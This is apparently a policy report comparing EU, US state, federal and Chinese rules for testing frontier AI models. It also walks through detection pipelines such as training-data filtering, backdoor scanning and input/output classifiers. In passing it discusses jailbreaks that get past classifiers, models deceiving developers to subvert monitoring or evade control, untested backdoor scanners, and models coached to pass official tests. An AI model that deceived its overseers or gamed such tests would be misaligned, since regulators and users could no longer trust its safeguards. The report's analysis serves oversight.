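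- **Messages to AI companies**, 28 in all, identify trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June and the last 17 September.

The government was therefore clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. The framework is also only seven pages long. The Code of Practice needs several appendices to explain what makes a test rigorous and a tester independent, so the American document probably leaves most of that to the agencies or to the classified benchmark.

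Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Protect Democracy says the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, so a company might cooperate out of fear even though the order forbids nothing. The index supports part of the criticism, because it shows that the government clears the customers who get a covered model early. But it lists no record in which the government approves or refuses a public release, and the order still bars reading section 3 as a licensing power.

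In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on American companies for early access to most of the leading models. If the framework prevents this sharing, the institute might have to wait until release to test them, and developers would lose early testing by a team that sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports in 2025.

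On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate commitment with the White House that includes independent audits and "robust internal controls". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the arrangement remains self-regulation. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have published the framework, so participating developers cannot point customers to a public account of what the government tests, and anyone outside the government and those companies has to take the tests on faith. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for strengthening the order, warns against accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

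### New York's plan to test models itself

On 10 November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a state centre that will test AI systems. According to Sina Finance's report *纽约州州长霍楚尔推出全美首个州级AI测试项目* (2026), she presented it as a response to federal inaction and argued that the risks were too high to rely on the companies' word.

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research will be at Binghamton University, a state university, and will use computers from the state's Empire AI programme (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, is giving $30 million, and the state and its university system are adding $25 million for research. The centre will also train AI safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*,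 2026).

CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that the center's researchers will examine whether systems are safe and secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Trying to manipulate a system tests its safeguards. Looking for dangerous results could test either its capabilities or its safeguards, depending on whether the researchers can switch the safeguards off.

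Governments probably cannot test AI models before release, at least without the developer's help. Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, describes a state centre that will check companies' work instead of taking their word for it, but Sina Finance reports that its researchers will get only the information that companies must disclose by law. Models still in development will stay confidential. The state hopes to open the centre before its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, which the researchers are supposed to review.

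Unless developers volunteer more, the centre will mostly test models that the public already has. It could still attack the classifiers on a released chatbot and compare the results with what the developer promised in its protocol. If a company had written that its filters block requests for help with cyber-attacks, and the centre's researchers got such help in an afternoon, they would have found a flaw that the company's own records might never have revealed and that its customers had been exposed to since release. The researchers would find it much harder to check a claim about the company's training data, because they would have neither the data nor a version of the model without its classifiers.

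## US state laws: published safety frameworks and independent audits

Three states have now passed laws requiring the kind of safety protocols that New York's planned test centre is supposed to review. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment rewriting it in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

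Under all three laws, a large developer must write and publish its own rules for managing the most serious risks, and it faces a penalty if it breaks them. From 2028, Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. None of the laws specifies which tests a developer must run or what results are acceptable.

### Which developers and models the laws cover

*California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA), the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model in almost identical terms, as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's.

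Anyone who trains a frontier model has a few duties, such as publishing a short report at release. More extensive duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would have to report serious incidents but would not need a safety framework. The main penalty clauses also apply only to large developers.

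A company that learned to build better models with less computation could release a very capable model that none of these laws covered. California's Department of Technology must consider this problem and recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

The laws concern only catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

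- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Detection pipelines often look for much more than this. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents clearly addresses the first item. A classifier that blocks a criminal's requests for help writing malicious software may address none of them, because the criminal would be overseeing the attack. A developer could therefore argue that it did not need to mention the second classifier in its framework. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, however, have to assess whether their models could help with large-scale cyber-attacks.

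The laws also contain little about attacks on the model itself and do not mention data poisoning. The closest requirement is that companies describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised modification or transfer.

### What the published framework has to contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework covers ten topics, and five of them bear directly on testing and security:

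- how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
- how it applies mitigations on the basis of those assessments
- how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations
- how it secures unreleased weights

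The other topics include incident response, internal governance and the use of technical standards. The last could give a voluntary standard some legal force, because a company whose framework said it tested every model in line with ETSI's EN 304 223 would have to do so.

California and Illinois have looser wording on third parties than New York. They require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the subject. A company could probably comply by writing that it invites outside testers when its own staff lack the expertise, even if it then invited nobody. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. Its lawmakers also created an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could become stricter without a new law.

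| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty | Already applies | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Level of detail | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
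| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

### The report at release

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A small developer's report contains basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The Illinois version requires these summaries to be machine-readable.

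A summary gives much less evidence than the EU's Model Report. An American developer could write that its classifier blocked 98% of dangerous requests in internal tests and that no outside evaluator took part, without saying whether the testers had used jailbreaks. But anyone can read the American report, while the full Model Report goes to the AI Office.

The report is due when the developer first makes the model available to a third party, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This could affect the federal scheme that gives "trusted partners" early access to some models. A bank that received a model to find flaws in its own software would be using the model rather than developing or evaluating it, so the developer would probably have to publish the report weeks before the public got the model.

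The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. If the classifier that blocked 98% of plain requests had blocked only 60% of jailbreaks, a company that published the first figure as if it covered both would be taking a legal risk. But the prohibition exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that had never tested jailbreaks might have a better defence than one that had.

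### How a promise makes a pipeline binding

These laws do not require a developer to have a detection pipeline. If a developer describes one in its framework, however, it must comply with that description.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that, for any model that reaches its threshold for biological weapons, it will screen every request and answer with a classifier and have its red team attack the classifier for 200 hours before release. If the company later releases a cheaper version of such a model without screening the answers, to save money, or stops the red team after 50 hours to meet a deadline, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty, even if nobody has misused the model.

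If another company promised only "appropriate safeguards, tested as necessary" and made the same two decisions, an attorney general would find it hard to prove a breach. The laws therefore give companies a reason to be vague, because specific commitments are the easiest to break, even though they are the most useful to readers. New York's requirement for detail counters this incentive, but how strongly will depend on the new office.

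A company can also change its commitments. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it can act on the change before publishing it. The first company could delete its 200-hour commitment on 1 March, release a model on 2 March after 50 hours of testing, and publish the new framework on 31 March. The transparency report due on 2 March would limit this somewhat, because a report implying that the old framework still applied could be misleading.

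### Incidents and penalties

Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm that results from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

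If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most failures of a detection pipeline would not qualify as reportable incidents. If a researcher found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, the developer would not have to report it unless catastrophic harm followed. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not have to be reported either if nobody was hurt. Only the last kind of incident can involve a monitoring failure before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

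State officials will thus learn about disasters quickly but may hear little about the near misses that could help prevent them. Large developers must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and far less for the largest developers, while fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the US penalties. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fine, particularly if the public can compare what the company promised with what it did.

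### Illinois's annual audit

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a significant new obligation "with no analog in California or New York law". *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from another law firm, Cooley, presents it as a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

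Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. The state's framework duty starts on the same day, although companies will usually have frameworks already because of California's law. Illinois sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that hired its auditor in December 2028 might not publish its first report until well into 2029.

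**The auditor's independence and skills.** Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring such people.

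**Access.** The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. To protect trade secrets or public safety, the developer can impose security rules that, for example, restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The act does not make clear whether "materials" include the model itself. Without access to the model, an auditor could confirm that a red-team report existed but could not repeat the attacks.

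The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where this would help. In another part of the report, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for implementing the rules and enough authority to do so.

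Illinois lawmakers did not define substantial compliance. Suppose a company promised 200 hours of red-teaming for each of five models, completed them for four, and stopped after 180 hours on the fifth. An auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance and might not even consider the missing 20 hours material. That finding would be much harder to defend if the company had skipped testing its most dangerous model altogether, even though it would still have kept its promise for four of the five models. Auditors will have a lot of discretion in cases between these two.

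**Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can request access to the report, but the developer can still redact what it considers necessary for reasons such as trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

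The act has separate sections on incident reports and whistleblower protection, and the mandatory audit covers neither. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if it had failed to report an incident.

### Following the framework, or having safeguards that work

The Illinois auditor judges whether the developer followed its framework and met the section's other requirements. The act does not require the auditor to attack the model, measure a miss rate or decide whether the risks are acceptable.

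The audit can still produce evidence about a safeguard if the framework contains a commitment about that safeguard's performance. The table shows four commitments a company might make about the same classifier.

| Commitment in the framework | What the auditor would check | What a favourable finding would show |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses appropriate safeguards | Whether it has safeguards that it can defend as appropriate | Very little about the classifier |
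| A classifier screens every request | Whether the classifier was running on all the traffic | That the classifier exists and was switched on |
| A red team attacks the classifier for 200 hours before release | Records of the attacks | That people looked for weaknesses, and perhaps what they found |
| The company releases a model only if the classifier misses at most 5% of jailbreaks in a specified test | Whether the test took place and gave this result | How well the classifier performed, if the test was a good one |

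Only the last commitment gives the auditor a result on how well the classifier works, and even then the company chooses the test. If its testers used only public jailbreaks, the auditor could confirm a miss rate of 4% without learning how well the classifier would handle new attacks. The auditor could criticise the choice of test in the recommendations, but the company would still have complied.

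The ban on misleading statements is also in the section that the auditor examines, so a company that had called its classifier highly effective might have to show the auditor why it believed this. However, a reasonable statement made in good faith is lawful even if it turns out to be wrong.

The assessment of "internal controls" may not include testing how well a developer's classifiers work. Auditors normally use the term for procedures that make sure a company's staff follow the rules, and the example in the act, the appointment of senior personnel, fits that meaning. An auditor could check who has the authority to switch off a classifier without checking how many dangerous requests it misses.

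### The case for this approach, and its critics

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, says that lawmakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose what they do so that government bodies can check it.

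This argument is persuasive for tests of detection pipelines, because attacks change quickly. If California had written a list of jailbreaks into law in 2025, developers might now be passing a test that no longer reflects the methods of serious attackers. But SB 53 does much more to support trust than verification. State officials receive reports, and the attorney general can sue, but the act itself gives neither the power to test a model or inspect a filter. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

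*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California's lawmakers noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information. The law therefore mainly makes existing promises enforceable and forces the less open companies to make promises too. It may also lead companies to promise less, because breaking a promise can now cost them money.

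*California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and that compliance could be a heavy burden. The concern about vulnerabilities is real, since a company would help attackers by publishing which languages its classifier failed in. All three laws let developers redact such details, which meets the objection but leaves the public with less evidence about the classifier. The objection about burden is weaker against these laws, because the framework and audit duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million.

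Another complaint is that rules differ between states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) emphasises how closely the three laws match. The second description fits the testing duties better so far, because a framework detailed enough for New York would probably satisfy the other two states.

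Objections to an earlier bill, SB 1047, shaped California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 over concerns that it was too broadly written and did not match its rules to the risks, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by the technology trade association CCIA. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than that bill and "very light-touch". In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of SB 315, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Their approval suggests the bill's audit is workable, but it could also mean they expect to pass it easily.

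### Proposals in Congress and the states

Several proposals would change or replace these laws. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of the federal ones.

- **A federal law based on the state laws.** In OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the company proposes that Congress adopt the shared requirements of the three state laws. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Federal law would then override the states' own rules, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank.
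- **Bills and drafts in Congress.** The same commentary mentions a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. In September, OpenAI was also backing a measure called FRONTIER, as reported by Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.
- **An industry testing body.** Rubio-Licht also describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.
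- **More state laws.** CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from another think tank, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those based on published safety frameworks. A Californian proposal would go further by stationing independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

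Congress could override Illinois's SB 315, including its audit requirement, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Illinois emergency management agency can also let developers comply with a federal law instead of SB 315, but only if that law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

Some states are preparing for audits in other ways. This year California passed one law on standards for AI auditors and another that creates a register of them, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bills.

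Voluntary audits may begin before compulsory ones. Under their September agreement with the White House, leading developers are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That is a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, but a developer that missed the deadline would break only a voluntary commitment.

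### How far a self-run pipeline satisfies these laws

In California and New York, a large developer can comply with the law using a pipeline that it designed, runs and tests itself. It describes the pipeline in its framework, runs it as described, and summarises its own risk assessments when it releases a model. It must disclose if no outside evaluator took part, but neither law requires outside evaluation before release.

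Each part of the pipeline can support a different part of the framework. Filtering virology papers out of training data and screening requests with a classifier are both mitigations against biological weapons. Monitoring user accounts could help the developer identify incidents, and scanning a model for hidden behaviour could help the developer decide whether the model might evade its control. The framework also has to cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, which a classifier that runs only on the public service would not address.

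From 2028, a developer covered by the Illinois law will also need records that an outsider can follow. If the developer promised to test its classifier before every release, an auditor will want to know which version it tested, when, and what it did about the failures. The auditor could use the pipeline's log of blocked requests to confirm that the classifier was running, but not that anyone had tested it.

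Keeping good records does not make up for a weak commitment. A company could commit to running a classifier, measuring its miss rate every quarter and discussing the figure at a meeting of senior staff. If the classifier missed 60% of jailbreaks, and the company measured this, discussed it, released the model anyway and misled nobody about it, the auditor could still find that the company had substantially complied.

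## China: numerical thresholds for filtering and testing

China's rules set numerical thresholds that European and American lawmakers leave to developers. Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company must filter all its training data, show that at least 90% of the model's sampled answers avoid 31 listed risks, and let officials test the service.

### The route to release

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other bodies in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities are exempt if they develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

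Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, this covers all typical public chatbots and image generators.

A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the procedure:

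1. The company gets the filing form from the provincial internet regulator.
2. It assesses its own service, writes the documents and prepares test accounts.
3. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the service. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again.
4. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

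The company must submit its list of blocked keywords and its test questions with the assessment report. It must also supply some test accounts with its additional filtering switched on and others with it switched off, so that officials can see how the model behaves by itself and how much the filtering changes its responses. American and British government testers can make this comparison only if the developer agrees.

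An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through registration, a lighter procedure that does not require a security assessment report. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, lets the provider carry out the security assessment itself or hire a third party. If the provider does it itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part must all sign the report. The newer national standard has no rule on who carries out the assessment. The Guangzhou guide treats the assessment as the company's internal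 work, but the company cannot issue its own filing number.

### How binding the numbers are

The 2024 document, TC260-003, was the forerunner of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. This section uses the English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". The standard's drafters chose "security" for its official English title, while CSET mostly chose "safety" because of the standard's subject matter.

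A catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes the standard as recommended, so it is not binding as a law is. But its drafters wrote it to support filing, registration and testing, and a company that ignored it would presumably have trouble getting a filing number.

Only two of the numbers are in the standard's main requirements. The rest are in Appendix B, which contains reference methods for assessment. In TC260-003, the sample sizes and pass rates were requirements, and only the sizes of the keyword library and question banks were recommendations, so the newer text is formally less strict.

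| What the assessor checks | Sample or size | Result needed | Status in GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or harmful content | Requirement |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | Reference method |
| Training data, by machine | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | Reference method |
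| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None | Reference method |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by machine, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable | The 90% is a requirement, the sampling a reference method |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused | Reference method |
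| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused | Reference method |

Companies seem to treat the appendix as a test they have to pass. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the 2,000 questions and the 95% refusal rate as requirements for launch.

### A filter with a number to reach

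The European and American rules let developers decide how well a filter has to work. The Chinese standard requires filtering, suggests keywords, classifiers and manual checks as methods, and sets numerical thresholds for the result.

The figures for training data limit how much prohibited content remains, which is different from limiting the filter's miss rate. Suppose a company collects 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 contain prohibited content. This is the most that the 5% limit allows. To reach 96%, the filter has to remove only 1,042 of them:

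(5,000 − 1,042) ÷ (100,000 − 1,042) = 4.0%

Ignoring sampling error, a filter that missed 79% of the prohibited documents could therefore pass the manual check. If the company had started with cleaner sources, it could pass with a filter that caught nothing.

The machine check may be easier to pass than the human review, despite its higher target of 98%. Appendix B describes classifiers as tools both for filtering training data and for assessing generated content, and it does not forbid a company from checking its data with the same classifier that filtered them. That classifier would miss the same documents both times, so the human review of 4,000 items is much better evidence.

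The two refusal-rate thresholds come closer to measuring how well a safeguard works, because they limit both the miss rate and the false alarm rate to 5%. The questions the model must not refuse have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so in principle a chatbot that refused every question about politics would fail.

### What the thresholds cover

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or promoting terrorism, pornography or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Another 12 are split between two groups, one for business violations such as copyright infringement and one for violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

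In a bank of 2,000 questions, at least 850 must concern the first two groups, political content and discrimination, and at least 280 must concern the other three. The company can choose the remaining 870. The keyword library and the bank of questions to refuse need to cover only the first two groups.

No category names weapons or malware. An assessor might count instructions for making a nerve agent as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the company does not have to ask its chatbot any questions about nerve agents. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test to this warning, and the national standard does not include the warning among its requirements.

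The standard covers attacks on the model but sets no numerical threshold for them. Providers have to inspect the model regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. This requirement is more explicit than the EU's Code of Practice. Under Appendix B, the assessor checks only whether the company has a technical plan for detecting backdoors and records of having used it. A company could pass with a scanner that had never found a backdoor, because nobody has to test the scanner on a planted one. The assessor also judges the monitoring of malicious inputs from plans and logs.

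The standard also does little to test against attackers who adapt. The company writes its own test questions, and the standard does not require them to include jailbreaks or to be difficult. A chatbot that refuses 95% of plainly worded questions might answer most of them once someone rephrases them or replaces the blocked keywords with code words. The monthly updates to the question banks could help if the company added new attacks, but it could just add more plain questions.

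The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it does not require them to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A model could therefore score well only because it had learned the answers.

### How the filing works in practice

Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing is a formality or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reported lawyers' observations that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, also quoted there, argued that regulators withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. After interviewing Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, Bit Wise reached a view closer to Sheehan's. Officials got access to models before release, could keep them offline, and sometimes made companies retrain them over several rounds.

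According to the lawyers, a company could not really fail, because it could always adjust the model and apply again, though some might have to keep doing so for a long time. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced its tests to agencies they did not name. No official source explained what the testers asked, but everyone interviewed expected content to matter most. These interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers described the procedure as constantly changing.

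The volume of filings has grown a great deal since then. Bit Wise counted 190 filed models in August 2024, and the CAC added 133 services in September and October 2026 alone, about two a day. One lawyer said in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up. Provincial regulators share the work, but it seems unlikely that experts now spend weeks attacking every new service.

*China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) compares the system to dictating the ingredients of a dish and then tasting it before it is served. The agencies that Telecomlive describes train chatbots to pass the test. This is a reason to be careful with the pass rates, since a model coached for one kind of question may do much worse on others. Coaching is harder if officials keep their own questions secret.

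### Frontier risks

Chinese authorities have written more about dangerous capabilities since 2024, mostly outside the filing system. TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, with an updated list of risks and countermeasures, according to the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Xinhua presents the framework as a way to build consensus and improve the response to risks, not as a test that a model has to pass. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the 2024 and 2025 versions already dealt with the loss of human control over AI, and that the government is now writing more concrete rules for AI agents.

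*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that authorities had started building a benchmark to evaluate models for risks including data leaks and false answers. An industry standard on risk management, YD/T 7173-2026, took effect on 1 November 2026. Under the standard, companies grade their risks at four levels. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that it also calls for model audits, independent verification of how a system runs and what it produces, and a channel for outside oversight. The verification could involve outside assessors, depending on how strictly people read "independent".

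### Where a company's own pipeline is enough

The Chinese standard gives a provider's own detection pipeline a larger formal role than the European and American rules do. The provider must filter its training data, inspect its model for backdoors, screen what users type, and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. TC260-003 set the limit at three such entries in a row or five in a day, but the national standard lets the provider set its own.

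A filter on the model's answers does not count towards the 90% pass rate, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any further processing. Suppose a company's model gives acceptable answers to 82% of the test questions, and a classifier then blocks nearly all the bad ones, so that users see acceptable answers 99% of the time. The company still falls short and has to improve the model itself, for example with cleaner data or more training.

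The company can produce all the evidence for its assessment report with its own staff, questions and classifiers. Officials then test the service themselves, so the report alone is not enough for the chatbot to be released.

The company's own checks become more important again after release. The standard requires a procedure for repeating the assessment in-house after an important update, and under Appendix B the assessor looks for records of each reassessment. Companies also have to amend their filings when certain details change, but the CAC listed only one amended filing in September and October 2026, among more than 1,200 filed services. Developers update their models far more often than that, so officials have probably not re-examined most of the versions that people now use.

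## How a detection pipeline works, stage by stage

At each of its four stages, a detection pipeline examines something, scores it and acts on the score.

| Stage | What goes in | Basis for the decision | What comes out | What the developer can log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents, with records of their sources | Keywords, a classifier's score, human checks | A smaller dataset | Each removal, and the rule or score behind it |
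| Finished model | The model's files | Whether a particular phrase abruptly changes the model's behaviour | A verdict and a list of suspected triggers | The version scanned, the candidate phrases and their scores |
| Inputs and outputs | A user's request and the model's answer | Classifiers' scores | The answer, or a refusal | The scores, the action and the flagged text |
| User accounts | An account's history | The number and pattern of flags, then human review | No action, a warning, a restriction or a ban | The evidence and the decision |

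### Filtering the training data

A developer starts by recording where each document came from and when it was downloaded. Software then removes duplicates, for example by computing a short fingerprint of each document and discarding any document whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. This saves computation and defeats an attacker who plants the same page thousands of times, but not one who varies the wording.

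The remaining documents go through a filter for dangerous content. Keyword rules are fast but crude, because "pathogen" can appear in a hospital's hygiene leaflet as well as in a paper on biological weapons. A classifier can consider the whole text but needs far more computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. The researchers wanted a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and they used a relatively harmless set of biology topics as a stand-in for the dangerous material.

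1. **Keywords.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on those topics. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of the terms, which covered about 92% of the main training data.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model gave each remaining document a probability of being dangerous, and the filter removed those above a threshold. The researchers had trained this classifier on 198,184 documents, including experts' examples of both dangerous and ordinary biology.

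The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, because it ran only on the documents that the keywords had flagged.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document the keywords flagged. For a third, they added the classifier in the last phase of training, which used 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. In that phase, the keywords flagged 9.36% of the documents and the classifier confirmed 4.96% of the total, so the pipeline kept nearly half of the documents that the keywords alone would have removed.

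To test what the models knew, the researchers used a public set of four-option biology questions. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

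This is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but weaker evidence about weapons, because a test of facts does not measure whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. These models were also small and had not been trained to hold a conversation.

Automated filters still need human checks. Staff can read a random sample of the documents the filter kept to look for dangerous ones, and a sample of those it removed to see what useful text the model will lose. Sampling works well for finding common problems but often misses rare ones. If one document in 100,000 is dangerous, reviewers who read 4,000 will probably not see any.

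### Filtering out a skill: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to remove a skill, rather than a set of facts, from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

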